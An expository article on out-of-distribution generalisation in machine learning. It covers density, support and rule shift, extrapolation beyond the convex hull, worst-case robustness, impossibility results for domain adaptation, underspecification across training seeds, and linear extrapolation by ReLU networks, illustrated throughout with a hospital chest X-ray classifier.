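# Out-of-distribution generalisation from a single training distribution: its limits, and what can be asked of a model where data are sparse

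## What counts as outside the training distribution?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is the ability of a machine-learning model to give correct answers on data from a different source than its training data. In most machine learning, developers test a model on new examples from the same source. Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, explains the difference with a translation program trained on United Nations documents. New UN documents are an in-distribution test, while requests from ordinary users, which have more colloquial phrasing and different sentence lengths, are an OOD test.

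Many of the studied cases come from medicine. Suppose a hospital trains a classifier to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, using only images from its own archive. Will the classifier work at another hospital across town? Will it work at the same hospital two winters later? Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied the first question in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 chest radiographs from three institutions. Answering either question exactly requires a few definitions.

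### What test accuracy promises

The hospital's patients, scanners and doctors together form a process that produces pairs, each consisting of an image $x$ and the correct answer $y$. A probability distribution, as *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines it, is a function that describes how likely the different outcomes of such a process are. The training distribution is the one behind the examples the model learned from. It splits into two factors,

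$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x),$$

where $P(x)$ describes how often each image turns up and $P(y \mid x)$ describes what the correct answer is, given the image. Because an X-ray has so many possible shades in so many pixels, any one exact image has a probability of practically zero. Statisticians therefore work with density, the probability per unit of volume around a point.

The support of a distribution is the set of inputs it can produce. If the training images come from a hospital that treats only adults, images of newborns lie outside the support. Images of adults whose organs mirror the usual arrangement lie inside it, but in a sparse region, because such people are so rare that the training set may hold one example or none.

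A loss $\ell$ scores each answer against the truth, for instance 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The risk of a model $f$ is its average loss under a stated distribution, $R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x),y)]$, and with the 0-or-1 loss the risk is simply the error rate. Nobody can compute the true average, since nobody has the whole distribution. Ordinary training puts the average over the $n$ available examples in its place and picks the model that makes it smallest:

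$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i),y_i).$$

This is empirical risk minimisation (ERM).

Developers usually test a trained model by setting aside a random part of the data before training and measuring the model's accuracy on it. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) treats this random split as the natural test of in-distribution performance, and it works well for that purpose. If the classifier gets 94% of 10,000 independent test images right, the standard error of that figure is about 0.24 percentage points, regardless of how the model works internally.

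A test set is independent of the training set only if no patient appears in both. In the material of Zech and colleagues, 112,120 of the images came from 30,805 patients, an average of between three and four each, so a split that ignores this puts images of the same lungs in both sets. Even a split by patient estimates only the average loss under the distribution that supplied the data. It doesn't measure performance on a small group of patients within that average, or on patients from elsewhere. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* criticises developers of X-ray algorithms for often taking test images from the same population sample as the training images, and so typically estimating only internal performance.

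### Density shift, support shift and rule shift

The distribution can change in three ways between training and use.

In a density shift, the same inputs remain possible but their frequencies change. Suppose 2% of the archive consists of bedside images, which staff take with a portable machine when a patient cannot stand, and the classifier errs on 40% of these and 5% of the rest. Its overall error rate is 5.7%. If an epidemic raises the share of bedside images to half, the error rate rises to 22.5%, although the model and the kinds of image are the same. The density ratio, which is how many times more likely an input is in use than in training, is 25 for the bedside images.

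A support shift introduces inputs that the training distribution could not have produced. For example, the adult hospital opens a neonatal ward, and the classifier receives images of chests a few centimetres across. The training density is zero for these images, so the density ratio is undefined. The archive holds no evidence about them, whereas under a density shift it holds at least some evidence, though perhaps too little, about the inputs that have become common.

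Rule shift, or concept shift, changes the correct answer for the same image. The hospital might adopt a new guideline under which a faint shadow no longer counts as pneumonia. The rule can also change without a new guideline if the image does not settle the diagnosis, because the probability of disease then depends on how common the disease is. For example, a haze might appear in 60% of patients with COVID-19 and 10% of patients without it. If 30% of patients have the disease, a patient with the haze has it with probability 0.72. If only 2% have it, the probability falls to 0.11, and the best answer for the same image changes from yes to no.

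The research literature uses somewhat different categories. *Data-centric Artificial Intelligence* (2023) distinguishes covariate shift, in which the inputs change, from label shift, in which the proportions of the answers change, and from a general shift that changes both. The haze is a case of label shift, because the share of sick patients fell and the rule for reading an image changed with it. Covariate shift covers both density shift and support shift. For example, *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out of Distribution Detection* (2023) defines one kind of OOD sample by a changed $P(x)$ and an unchanged $P(y \mid x)$, which does not separate inputs that were rare in training from inputs that could never have appeared there.

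Real changes usually combine several kinds of shift. Another hospital has different patients, scanners and diagnostic habits all at once, and *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) lists patient demographics and hospital protocols among the differences a medical-image classifier may encounter. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) found that networks for detecting COVID-19 in X-rays were accurate on images from sources they had seen but performed poorly on images from new sources. They attributed the gap to the networks' use of features such as differences between X-ray machines or in how patients were positioned. Such features are called spurious because they predict the answer in training but may not do so elsewhere.

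Data from a single hospital can also come from more than one distribution. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) used two sets of patients from one institution: 9,860 people X-rayed between February 2020 and February 2021, and 5,893 X-rayed between March 2020 and January 2022. They trained a COVID-19 classifier on images from the first set and measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.76 on the first set and 0.67 on the second.

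A different share of sick patients cannot explain this drop by itself, because the AUC does not depend on that share. Either the images of sick or healthy patients had changed, or the first AUC was partly due to a lucky split of the data. The researchers examined the second possibility by redrawing the training partition 200 times. The images could have changed for several reasons. In *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs*, Shenouda, Flerlage and colleagues (2023) had earlier examined acquisition settings, clinical factors and patient demographics, any of which can vary within one institution.

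### Why "a different distribution" is too loose

By the usual definition, data are OOD if their distribution differs from the training distribution. Arjovsky takes this literally and counts any statistical difference, including a change in the frequency of certain words. Under this reading, nearly every real use of a model is OOD. For a model trained on last January's X-rays, this January's X-rays and photographs of cats would both be OOD, so saying that the model "generalises out of distribution" gives little idea of what it can do.

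Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, call this definition "difference-in-distribution" and warn that, in practice, it may lead researchers to believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when they have done so only for a limited kind. Farquhar and Gal instead propose four kinds: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions.

Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts*, use and define the first three. A transformed distribution results from applying a well-defined alteration to the original data, such as noise, a rotation, or an adversarial perturbation (a small change designed to mislead the model). For the hospital, this would be its own images as recorded by a failing detector. A related distribution comes from a similar setting with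 a somewhat different deployment or task, like the X-rays from across town. A complement distribution covers what the original leaves out, either unseen classes or unseen regions of the input space, such as a wrist fracture sent to the chest classifier by mistake. Yu and colleagues describe how researchers create synthetic data by simulating whole data sets from a causal diagram to produce one chosen shift, for instance a spurious feature whose link to the answer varies between environments.

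Results can differ considerably between kinds of out-of-distribution data. Gupta and colleagues studied methods that explain an image classifier by highlighting the regions it relies on. Their insertion score is high if the classifier's confidence in its answer rises quickly as the highlighted regions are added back to a blank picture. One existing method scored 0.73 on bird photographs from the original collection, 0.52 on a related collection of North American birds, 0.37 on noisy and distorted versions of the original photographs, and 0.31 on pictures of non-animals. These scores rate the explanations, not the classifier's accuracy, but averaging the last three into a single "OOD score" would have hidden the differences between them.

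Which kind a dataset belongs to also depends on the dataset it is compared with. The same paper uses CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small images in a hundred categories, in two ways. It treats the non-animal categories as the complement of the bird photographs, and the full collection as related to COCO, a set of everyday scenes.

Knowing the kind of shift doesn't settle how large it must be for an input to count as out-of-distribution. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) gives the example of images that get steadily brighter. The classifier's accuracy falls as brightness increases, but nothing in the images marks the point at which they stop being in-distribution, so whoever builds a test set has to choose the threshold.

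### The edge of the support

The support of the training distribution separates inputs that are possible under that distribution from inputs that are not, but nobody can observe it directly. The hospital has to estimate it from a finite number of images, which are scattered points in a space with one dimension per pixel.

The classical guess is that a point is outside the training distribution if it lies outside the convex hull of the training data, the smallest convex set that contains all of it. In two dimensions, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. An image lies in the hull if it is a weighted average of training images, with non-negative weights that add up to one. Prediction inside the hull is called interpolation and prediction outside it is called extrapolation, which is generally considered riskier.

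Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, showed that this picture fails when the data have many dimensions. They start from a theorem that Bárány and Füredi proved in 1988 about $N$ points drawn uniformly from a ball in $d$ dimensions, plus one more drawn the same way. As $d$ grows, the probability that the new point falls inside the hull of the others tends to 1 if $N$ is greater than $2^{d/2}/d$, and to 0 if $N$ is smaller. At 100 dimensions the threshold is around ten trillion points. A 28 by 28 pixel image has 784 dimensions, and the threshold then has more than a hundred digits.

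In high dimensions, most of a ball's volume lies near its boundary. With 784 dimensions, more than 99.9% of it is in the outermost hundredth of the radius, so almost every new point falls near the edge, outside the convex hull of the earlier points. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) likewise concludes that generalising from high-dimensional data requires extrapolation even when training and test examples come from one distribution. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) gives a simpler case, in which there are fewer examples than dimensions. The hull is then flat, like a sheet of paper in a room, and a new point will almost never lie on it.

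Real images, unlike random points in a ball, obey many regularities, and a few underlying variables may generate them all. That alone does not make new images more likely to fall within the convex hull of the training set. The relevant dimension is that of the smallest flat subspace containing the data, which can be much larger than the number of underlying variables. Balestriero and colleagues tested this with artificial data that lie along a single curve, so that one number fixes each example. A curve that bends enough can still need a subspace of many dimensions to contain it.

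They also tried the internal representations of a neural network, which turns each picture into a list of 512 numbers that separate the classes neatly. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs with a million training images in this experiment, they picked some of the 512 numbers at random and checked whether the test images fell inside the training hull. The share that did was 90% with 10 numbers, 26% with 20, and 1% with 30.

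So practically every X-ray the classifier will be given lies outside the hull of its training images. That includes the held-out test images, 94% of which it classifies correctly. An X-ray outside the hull is therefore not necessarily OOD in a sense that should worry the hospital, because easy and hard cases alike lie there. Balestriero and colleagues themselves conclude that being outside the hull does not indicate how well a model generalises.

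The hull also contains images that are outside the training distribution. The pixel-by-pixel average of two patients' X-rays lies inside the hull, but no scanner would produce such an image. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that test images fall outside the hull even in a 64-dimensional representation, but that the extent of the extrapolation is "significant yet limited". An image's distance and direction from the hull may therefore be informative even when the fact that it lies outside is not.

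Density is also a less reliable guide than it seems. A normal distribution in 784 dimensions, with a standard deviation of one in each, has its highest density at the centre. But nearly all its samples lie in a thin shell at a distance of about 28 from the centre, because there is far more volume there. Developers therefore can't tell from an input's density whether the model was trained on similar inputs.

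### Robustness as a demand with two parts

If no line in the input space separates the familiar from the unfamiliar, a requirement for robustness has to say in some other way where the model must work. It can do so by listing distributions. Arjovsky calls each distribution under which the task might be observed an environment, $e$, and writes $R^e(f)$ for the model's risk there. Over a set $\mathcal{E}$ of environments, the quantity to make small is the worst of these risks:

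$$R^{\mathrm{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}} R^e(f).$$

A robustness requirement then takes the form $R^{\mathrm{OOD}}(f) \le \varepsilon$. It has two parts, the set $\mathcal{E}$ of possible test distributions and the tolerated loss $\varepsilon$.

Arjovsky concedes that the maximum has drawbacks. An environment too noisy for any model to predict well can dominate it, and two models that do equally badly there get the same score even if one is much better everywhere else. An average over environments would avoid this, but it needs a probability for each environment, which developers can seldom supply when they do not know where their model will be used.

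The set does most of the work, as a small model of Arjovsky's makes clear. Let $Y$ be the severity of a disease, $X_1$ a measurement that helps to determine it, and $X_2$ a consequence of it, say the traces that treatment leaves in the image. In equations,

$$Y = X_1 + \text{noise}, \qquad X_2 = \beta Y + \text{noise},$$

where $X_1$ and both noise terms are independent normal variables with variance 1, and $\beta$ stands for the local habits of treatment. Suppose that $\beta = 10$ at the training hospital. With squared error as the loss, predicting $Y$ by $X_1$ has a risk of 1. Predicting it by $X_2/10$ has a risk of 0.01, and ordinary training will settle very close to that rule. Which of the two is more robust depends on which other hospitals count:

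| Prediction | Worst risk, $\beta$ from 9 to 11 | Worst risk, $\beta$ from 9 to 20 | Worst risk, any $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2/10$ | 0.03 | 2.01 | unbounded |

$X_2/10$ is the better choice if the model will be deployed only at hospitals with similar habits, and $X_1$ is better if their habits may vary more widely. We can't say which rule is more robust without specifying a range for $\beta$.

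If $\mathcal{E}$ contains only the training distribution, robustness is the same as ordinary test performance. If it contains every distribution, no classifier can meet any tolerance below 100% error, since for each classifier there is a distribution that produces a single image and pairs it with an answer the classifier does not give. Yu and colleagues therefore insist on restricting both the type and the degree of shift, and they doubt that one model can handle even all the reasonable shifts at once.

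The hospital could define a usable set in terms of the three shifts. It might require an error rate of at most 10% on any mix of its present patient groups in which no group is more than five times as common as in the archive, with the same scanners and diagnostic guideline. This limits the density ratio to 5 and excludes support shift and rule shift. The epidemic, where bedside images have a ratio of 25, and the neonatal ward both fall outside the set.

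## Why can data from one distribution not settle what a model should do elsewhere?

The hospital's robustness requirement left out the neonatal ward because the adult archive could not have produced a newborn's X-ray. Suppose the hospital wants the classifier to work there anyway, so it collects more adult images and trains for longer. Many rules give the same answers on every adult chest but different answers on newborns, and the hospital cannot tell these rules apart by collecting more adult images.

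### Rules that agree on all the training data

The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed this difficulty as a puzzle in 1946. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) retell it in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* with the invented word "grue", which means green until January 1, 2030 and blue thereafter. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far was green and, because 2030 has not arrived, also grue. The observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two hypotheses predict different colours for an emerald examined in 2031.

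Goodman argued that how complicated a rule looks depends on one's vocabulary. He was answering the objection that grue is needlessly complicated because its definition mentions a date. For people whose basic words were "grue" and "bleen" (blue until 2030 and green thereafter), "green" would be the complicated word, which they would have to define as grue until 2030 and bleen thereafter. A preference for simple rules may well be sensible, but people have to choose the measure of simplicity themselves, because observing emeralds doesn't provide one.

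Aaronson and his co-authors give a machine-learning version. A network learns to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, and in every training image the top-left pixel happens to be red. Two rules fit the training images perfectly:

| Photograph | Occurs in training? | Rule $f$: name the animal | Rule $g$: name the animal, but swap the names if the pixel is yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, red pixel | Yes | Cat | Cat |
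| Dog, red pixel | Yes | Dog | Dog |
| Cat, yellow pixel | Never | Cat | Dog |
| Dog, yellow pixel | Never | Dog | Cat |

A neural network can represent $g$ nearly as easily as $f$. The two have the same loss on each training image, and therefore the same average:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(g(x_i),y_i).$$

This holds for every $n$, so a larger training set does not break the tie. A held-out test set does not break it either, because its images come from the same distribution and also have red pixels.

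A cleverer method than ERM would not help, because the training data contain no clue to whether $f$ or $g$ is correct. Imagine two worlds, one where $f$ labels every photograph correctly and one where $g$ does. Both worlds produce the same training images with the same labels in the same proportions, so a learning method will return the same model in both (or, if it makes random choices, the same models with the same probabilities). If this model calls a cat with a yellow pixel a cat, it is wrong in the second world, and if it calls it a dog, it is wrong in the first. On photographs with yellow pixels, its error rates in the two worlds add up to 100%, so in at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time.

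The number of rival rules grows very quickly. If ten pixels are always red in training but might each be yellow in use, 1,023 colour combinations never appear in training. A rule can keep or swap the animals' names in each of them, which gives $2^{1023}$ rules with identical training loss. Aaronson and colleagues conclude that even when the two distributions, the sample and the set of candidate rules are fixed, success outside the training distribution depends on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, meaning which rules it favours by default.

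The argument as stated applies to support shift. Under a density shift, the training distribution does produce examples on which the rules differ, and enough of these will show which rule is correct. Aaronson and colleagues prove this for cases where the correct rule stays the same and is among the candidates. If no input is more than 25 times as likely in use as in training, then slightly more than 25 times the usual number of examples is enough for the usual guarantee. They add that their result does not cover most of the cases people care about, in which some inputs never occur in training.

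A finite archive also has gaps inside the support. If one X-ray in 10,000 shows a certain condition, then 37% of archives with 10,000 independent images will contain no example of it, just as if the condition lay outside the support. An archive also may not reveal a coming rule shift, because it can be exactly the same today whether or not the diagnostic guideline will change next year.

### A calculation with one environment

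Someone who looked through the cat and dog photographs might notice that a pixel never changes. But the same problem can arise when every feature varies and none looks suspicious, as in Arjovsky's model of disease severity from the previous section. With names for the noise terms, the model is

$$X_1 = N_0,\qquad Y = X_1 + N_1,\qquad X_2 = \beta Y + N_2,$$

where $N_0$, $N_1$ and $N_2$ are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Arjovsky assumes training data from two environments. Suppose instead that there is only one hospital, with $\beta = 10$.

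The best predictor there uses both features. $X_1$ is a reading of $Y$ with an error variance of 1, and $X_2/10$ is a reading of $Y$ with an error variance of 1/100. The best way to combine two independent readings is to weight each by the inverse of its variance, here 1 and 100:

$$\hat Y = \frac{1\cdot X_1 + 100\cdot X_2/10}{1+100} = \frac{1}{101}X_1+\frac{10}{101}X_2.$$

This predictor has a mean squared error of 1/101, or about 0.0099. Predicting $Y$ from $X_1$ alone has an error of 1, so ERM with enough data will converge to the combination.

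Now the hospital sends the predictor to another hospital, where treatment habits correspond to a different value $\beta'$. Substituting the new $X_2$ into the formula gives

$$Y-\hat Y=\frac{100-10\beta'}{101}X_1+\frac{101-10\beta'}{101}N_1-\frac{10}{101}N_2.$$

The three variables on the right are independent and have variance 1, so the risk is the sum of the squared coefficients:

$$R(\beta')=\frac{(100-10\beta')^2+(101-10\beta')^2+10^2}{101^2}.$$

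At $\beta'=10$ the error is 101/10,201, or about 0.0099, the same as in training. At $\beta'=-200$, which Arjovsky uses as an example of a catastrophic environment, it is about 865. Predicting from $X_1$ alone still has an error of 1, because $\beta$ does not affect the relation between $X_1$ and $Y$. The combined predictor does worse than $X_1$ alone once $\beta'$ falls below about 2.9 or rises above about 17.2, so a much less extreme change than −200 is enough.

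Could the first hospital have found the danger in its own records? Consider a second explanation of the same data, in which $X_2$ is a cause of the disease's severity:

$$X_2 = 10X_1 + M_1,\qquad Y=\frac{1}{101}X_1+\frac{10}{101}X_2+M_2,$$

where $M_1$ and $M_2$ are independent normal noise terms with variances 101 and 1/101. Under both explanations, the three variables are jointly normal with mean 0, $X_1$ has variance 1, $Y$ has variance 2 and $X_2$ has variance 201, and all the covariances agree as well. So the two joint distributions are identical, and no number of patients from this hospital could tell the explanations apart.

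The two explanations lead to opposite advice, however. Suppose the second is correct and another hospital has a different link between the two features, $X_2=-200X_1+M_1$. The combined predictor then keeps its error of 0.0099, while predicting by $X_1$ alone has an error of about 433. Choosing between the explanations requires outside knowledge of what causes what, or data from a second environment, where the relation between $Y$ and the two features would change under the first explanation and stay the same under the second.

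### Impossibility theorems and their conditions

The hospital might have some information about the new ward before the classifier is used there, such as X-rays of newborns that no doctor has yet diagnosed. Domain adaptation means learning from labelled examples of one distribution (the source) to do well on another (the target). Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied the version in which the learner also receives unlabelled examples from the target.

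They asked which assumptions would guarantee success. By a guarantee they mean that a single learning method, with sample sizes fixed in advance, comes close to the best rule in a given class for every source and target that satisfy the assumptions. They considered three common assumptions:

- **Covariate shift.** $P(y \mid x)$ is the same in the source and the target.
- **Similar inputs.** The source and target inputs have similar distributions. More exactly, for any two rules in the class, the set of inputs on which they disagree is about equally probable under both.
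- **A shared good rule.** At least one rule in the class has a low error on both the source and the target.

Ben-David and colleagues proved that, for any algorithm with no labelled examples from the target, covariate shift is not enough, even when combined with either similar inputs or a shared good rule. Covariate shift, the assumption researchers invoke most often, does not reduce the worst-case error.

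One of their examples, here with round numbers, shows how this can happen. The source produces the odd numbers between 0 and 999, all with the answer 0, and the target produces the even numbers, all with the answer 1. The rules are thresholds, which give 1 for every number below some point and 0 for the rest. Covariate shift holds because no number occurs in both distributions, so none can have conflicting answers. The two sets of inputs are also similar, since any interval contains almost the same share of each. But a threshold that makes no training errors gets at most one of the 500 even numbers right, so its error on the target is at least 99.8%.

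A method that happened to answer 1 for all even numbers would do no better in general, because a twin task in which the even numbers have the answer 0 supplies the same labelled and unlabelled data. Ben-David and colleagues note that the missing points could have a very small probability in the source, rather than zero, without changing the outcome.

The example also shows why covariate shift is a weak assumption. It constrains the target only at inputs the learner has already seen, and in a large domain the same input rarely appears twice. No two X-rays are identical pixel by pixel, so knowing that identical X-rays would have the same diagnosis helps little unless one also knows which differences between X-rays matter.

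A common remedy is to give more weight to training examples in regions where the target's inputs are frequent. Ben-David and colleagues describe two tasks with indistinguishable training data, where this reweighting greatly reduces the error on one task and greatly increases it on the other. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner later made much stronger assumptions about how the source and target are related, and assumed that a small class of rules contains one that is perfect for the target. The total number of examples needed still grew without limit as the number of possible inputs grew, although most could be unlabelled examples from the target, which are often easy to collect.

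These results concern finite samples. In *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021) assume that the training distribution is known exactly, which in effect allows unlimited data. In their setting a number $Y$ equals $f(X)$ plus noise, and hidden variables may influence both $X$ and the noise. A change between training and use is modelled as an intervention that replaces the process that sets $X$ but leaves the equation for $Y$ alone. A prediction rule generalises if, in every causal model that reproduces the training distribution, its worst-case squared error over these interventions is close to the best achievable.

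One of their impossibility results covers interventions that move $X$ outside its training support, into a region with nonzero volume, when $f$ can be any continuous function. To show that the interventions themselves don't cause the difficulty, the result requires either that at least one of them cuts the link between $X$ and the hidden variables, or that all of them leave the hidden variables' contribution to $X$ unchanged. Under these conditions, for any prediction rule and any number $c$, some causal model with the same training distribution makes the rule's worst-case error exceed the best achievable by at least $c$. This holds even if the training data determine $f$ exactly inside the support, because a continuous function can match the data up to the edge of the support and still take any values farther out.

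The result therefore depends heavily on how many functions $f$ could be. If we know that $f$ is a straight line, its values on an interval determine it everywhere, and the theorem no longer applies. But we cannot learn from the training distribution that $f$ continues as a straight line beyond the data.

Knowing that $f$ is a straight line is not always enough. Suppose that $X$ is the concentration of a drug in a patient's blood, $Y$ is the patient's blood pressure, and kidney function, which nobody has recorded, affects both. Pressure depends linearly on concentration. Concentration depends on the dose through some continuous function, which doctors know only for the doses they have tried. At a new dose, the concentration might barely change or it might jump. If it barely changes, the best prediction rule uses the association that kidney function creates between concentration and pressure.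 If it jumps, that association is misleading, and only the true line from concentration to pressure is safe. Christiansen and colleagues also prove that in such a setting no rule is close to the best in every model that fits the data, and that every rule except the true line can be arbitrarily bad.

### Identical training runs that differ elsewhere

The rival rules in these proofs are mathematical constructions. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) looked for such rivals among models produced by ordinary training. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. These models may behave quite differently elsewhere.

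D'Amour and colleagues begin with a textbook model of an epidemic, in which each infected person infects others at a rate $r$ and stays infectious for $D$ days on average. Early on, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, the number of infections grows exponentially at the rate $r-1/D$, so early case counts determine only this difference. For example, $r=0.3$ with $D=10$ and $r=0.7$ with $D=2$ both give a growth rate of 0.2 a day, but about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 4.5% in the second. Neither pair is contrived in the way that grue is. In their own simulations, D'Amour and colleagues obtained very different forecasts just by starting the fitting procedure from different values of $D$.

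Their main experiments use neural networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets chance elements of training such as the network's initial weights. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger collection of photographs, and fine-tuned it on ImageNet 30 times. They then stress-tested all the copies on versions of the ImageNet test photographs with strong artificial distortions, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs that show familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

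| Test images | ResNet-50, 50 copies | BiT, 30 copies |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, undistorted | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The 50 copies of ResNet-50 had nearly the same accuracy on undistorted images. On pixelated images the standard deviation of their accuracy was more than twenty times as large, so a developer who trained two copies could easily have found them several points apart. Accuracy on undistorted images was of little use in predicting which copy would do better on distorted ones. Every 95% confidence interval for the correlation between the two included zero, though with 50 copies such intervals are wide enough to include a modest correlation.

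The size of the effect varies a lot. The copies of ResNet-50 differed only slightly on images with changed brightness and on ObjectNet. Even on pixelated images, the differences between copies were small compared with the 56 points they lost on average. Most of that loss is common to all the copies, so it must come from something they share, such as the training images, the network's design or the training procedure. However, changing the seed is a very mild way to search for rival rules, so D'Amour and colleagues regard their method as a conservative indicator.

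They also distinguish underspecification from the kind of failure in Arjovsky's example. With $\beta=10$, the predictor that relies on $X_2$ is the best one for the training hospital, so every sufficiently long training run will produce it and fail in the same way. Underspecification can cause failures even when some predictor does very well both in training and elsewhere, because training may return another that is just as good on the training distribution but worse elsewhere.

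A medical test in the same paper resembles the hospital's situation. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on a type of camera not used in training. The copies' AUCs varied more on the new camera's 287 images than on the 3,712 ordinary test images, and the smaller sample did not easily explain the difference (one-sided $p=0.007$). Two copies predicted probabilities about equally accurately for each familiar camera, but their accuracy differed clearly on the new one. A similar test on photographs of skin conditions gave weaker evidence. Accuracy varied between copies more than chance would suggest for only one of four skin types ($p=0.03$), and four independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance about 11% of the time.

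Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, examined differences between seeds without repeating these stress tests. They collected standard deviations between seeds from earlier medical-imaging studies, which ranged from 0.002 to 0.024 on accuracy scales from 0 to 1. They then simulated how researchers compare two methods, using a typical value of 0.01. A lead of one percentage point was likely to be spurious whatever the size of the test set, and researchers needed a lead of more than three points to be confident. The standard deviations came from datasets with only a few hundred patients and may be smaller in larger ones, so Sanchez and colleagues call for a large-scale experiment to find out.

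Language models show the same sensitivity. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning recipe, changing only the seed, and scored the results on a fixed set of 1,000 questions. The choice of questions alone would give an uncertainty of about 3.4 percentage points either way, and the variation between training runs was roughly twice as large. This is evidence that identical recipes produce different models, but it does not show whether the models differ more on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones.

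### Real tasks and adversarial ones

A particular model may still succeed. The two-worlds argument shows that a learning method can't do well in both worlds, but it doesn't show which one we live in. If cats remain cats whatever the colour of a pixel, a method that happens to favour this rule will do very well. Aaronson and colleagues themselves write that no one seriously expects a practical system to fail their red-pixel test, and Ben-David and colleagues grant that adaptation clearly works in practice, for animals and people as well as machines.

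An impossibility theorem can be proved with just one bad case among all those its assumptions allow, and that case may be as strange as the alternating odd and even numbers. A common reply to the theorems is therefore that real tasks are not chosen by an adversary. For example, hospitals buy new scanners and admit different patients for reasons other than making a classifier fail.

A theoretical result from D'Amour and colleagues gives this reply some support. They analysed a simplified neural network whose first layer has random weights, and compared two copies that had different random weights but the same error on the training distribution. A small shift of the inputs, chosen to harm one copy, can roughly triple that copy's error while barely changing the other's. Finding such a shift requires knowing the random weights, and a new scanner is unlikely to produce one by accident. But a developer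 who sees only the ordinary test error cannot tell which shifts a given copy is vulnerable to, and some of those shifts may be common in practice.

Anyone who relies on the reply must also say what replaces the adversary. One option is to limit how far conditions may change, for instance by assuming that $\beta$ always lies between 9 and 11. Another is to replace the worst case with an average, which again requires a probability for each environment. Arjovsky adds that even with these probabilities the calculations would often be intractable. He also points out that ordinary training is a good way to reduce the average error when the training environments are a random sample of the environments to come; a single training environment gives a sample of only one.

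The severity example shows how much depends on these probabilities. Suppose that $\beta$ varies between hospitals according to a normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation $s$. Averaging $R(\beta')$ over this distribution gives the combined predictor an expected error of

$$\frac{200s^2+101}{10{,}201},$$

which is below 1 if $s$ is less than about 7.1 and above 1 if it is greater. So a hospital that wants the lower average error should use the combined predictor if treatment habits vary little and $X_1$ alone if they vary a lot. It cannot estimate $s$ from its own records, however many patients they contain, because all of those patients were treated under the same $\beta$.

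## What do trained networks do where they have no data?

The records of a single hospital cannot show which rule holds elsewhere, but training on them produces a model that returns an answer for every input, including kinds missing from the records, such as a newborn's X-ray. For those inputs, the answer depends on the inductive bias of the network and the training procedure. Researchers can observe that bias by training networks on data that fit more than one rule and then checking which rule the networks follow.

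### Straight lines outside the data

Many networks consist of ReLU units ("rectified linear units"). Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result $z$ if it is positive and zero if it is not:

$$\sigma(z)=\max(0,z).$$

Far enough from the origin in any fixed direction $v$, the output of a ReLU network changes at a constant rate. As $t$ increases, each first-layer unit switches on or off at most once along the points $tv$. Deeper units can switch more often, but only finitely many times, and after the last switch the output follows a straight line in $t$.

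If the last switch lies very far out, we can learn little from this fact about inputs just beyond the data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, showed that the straightening happens early. They proved that the slope of a two-layer network comes within $\varepsilon$ of its final value once $t$ is of the order of $1/\varepsilon$. The proof assumes squared error as the loss, an infinitely wide network and infinitely small training steps. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, a straight line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the predictions outside the training range.

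Suppose a network learns $y=x^2$ from inputs between 0 and 3, and beyond 3 it continues along the tangent at that point, which has a slope of 6. At $x=10$ it predicts 51, but the correct answer is 100. Xu and colleagues found that ReLU networks failed in this way on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions, although such networks can fit all three closely inside the training range.

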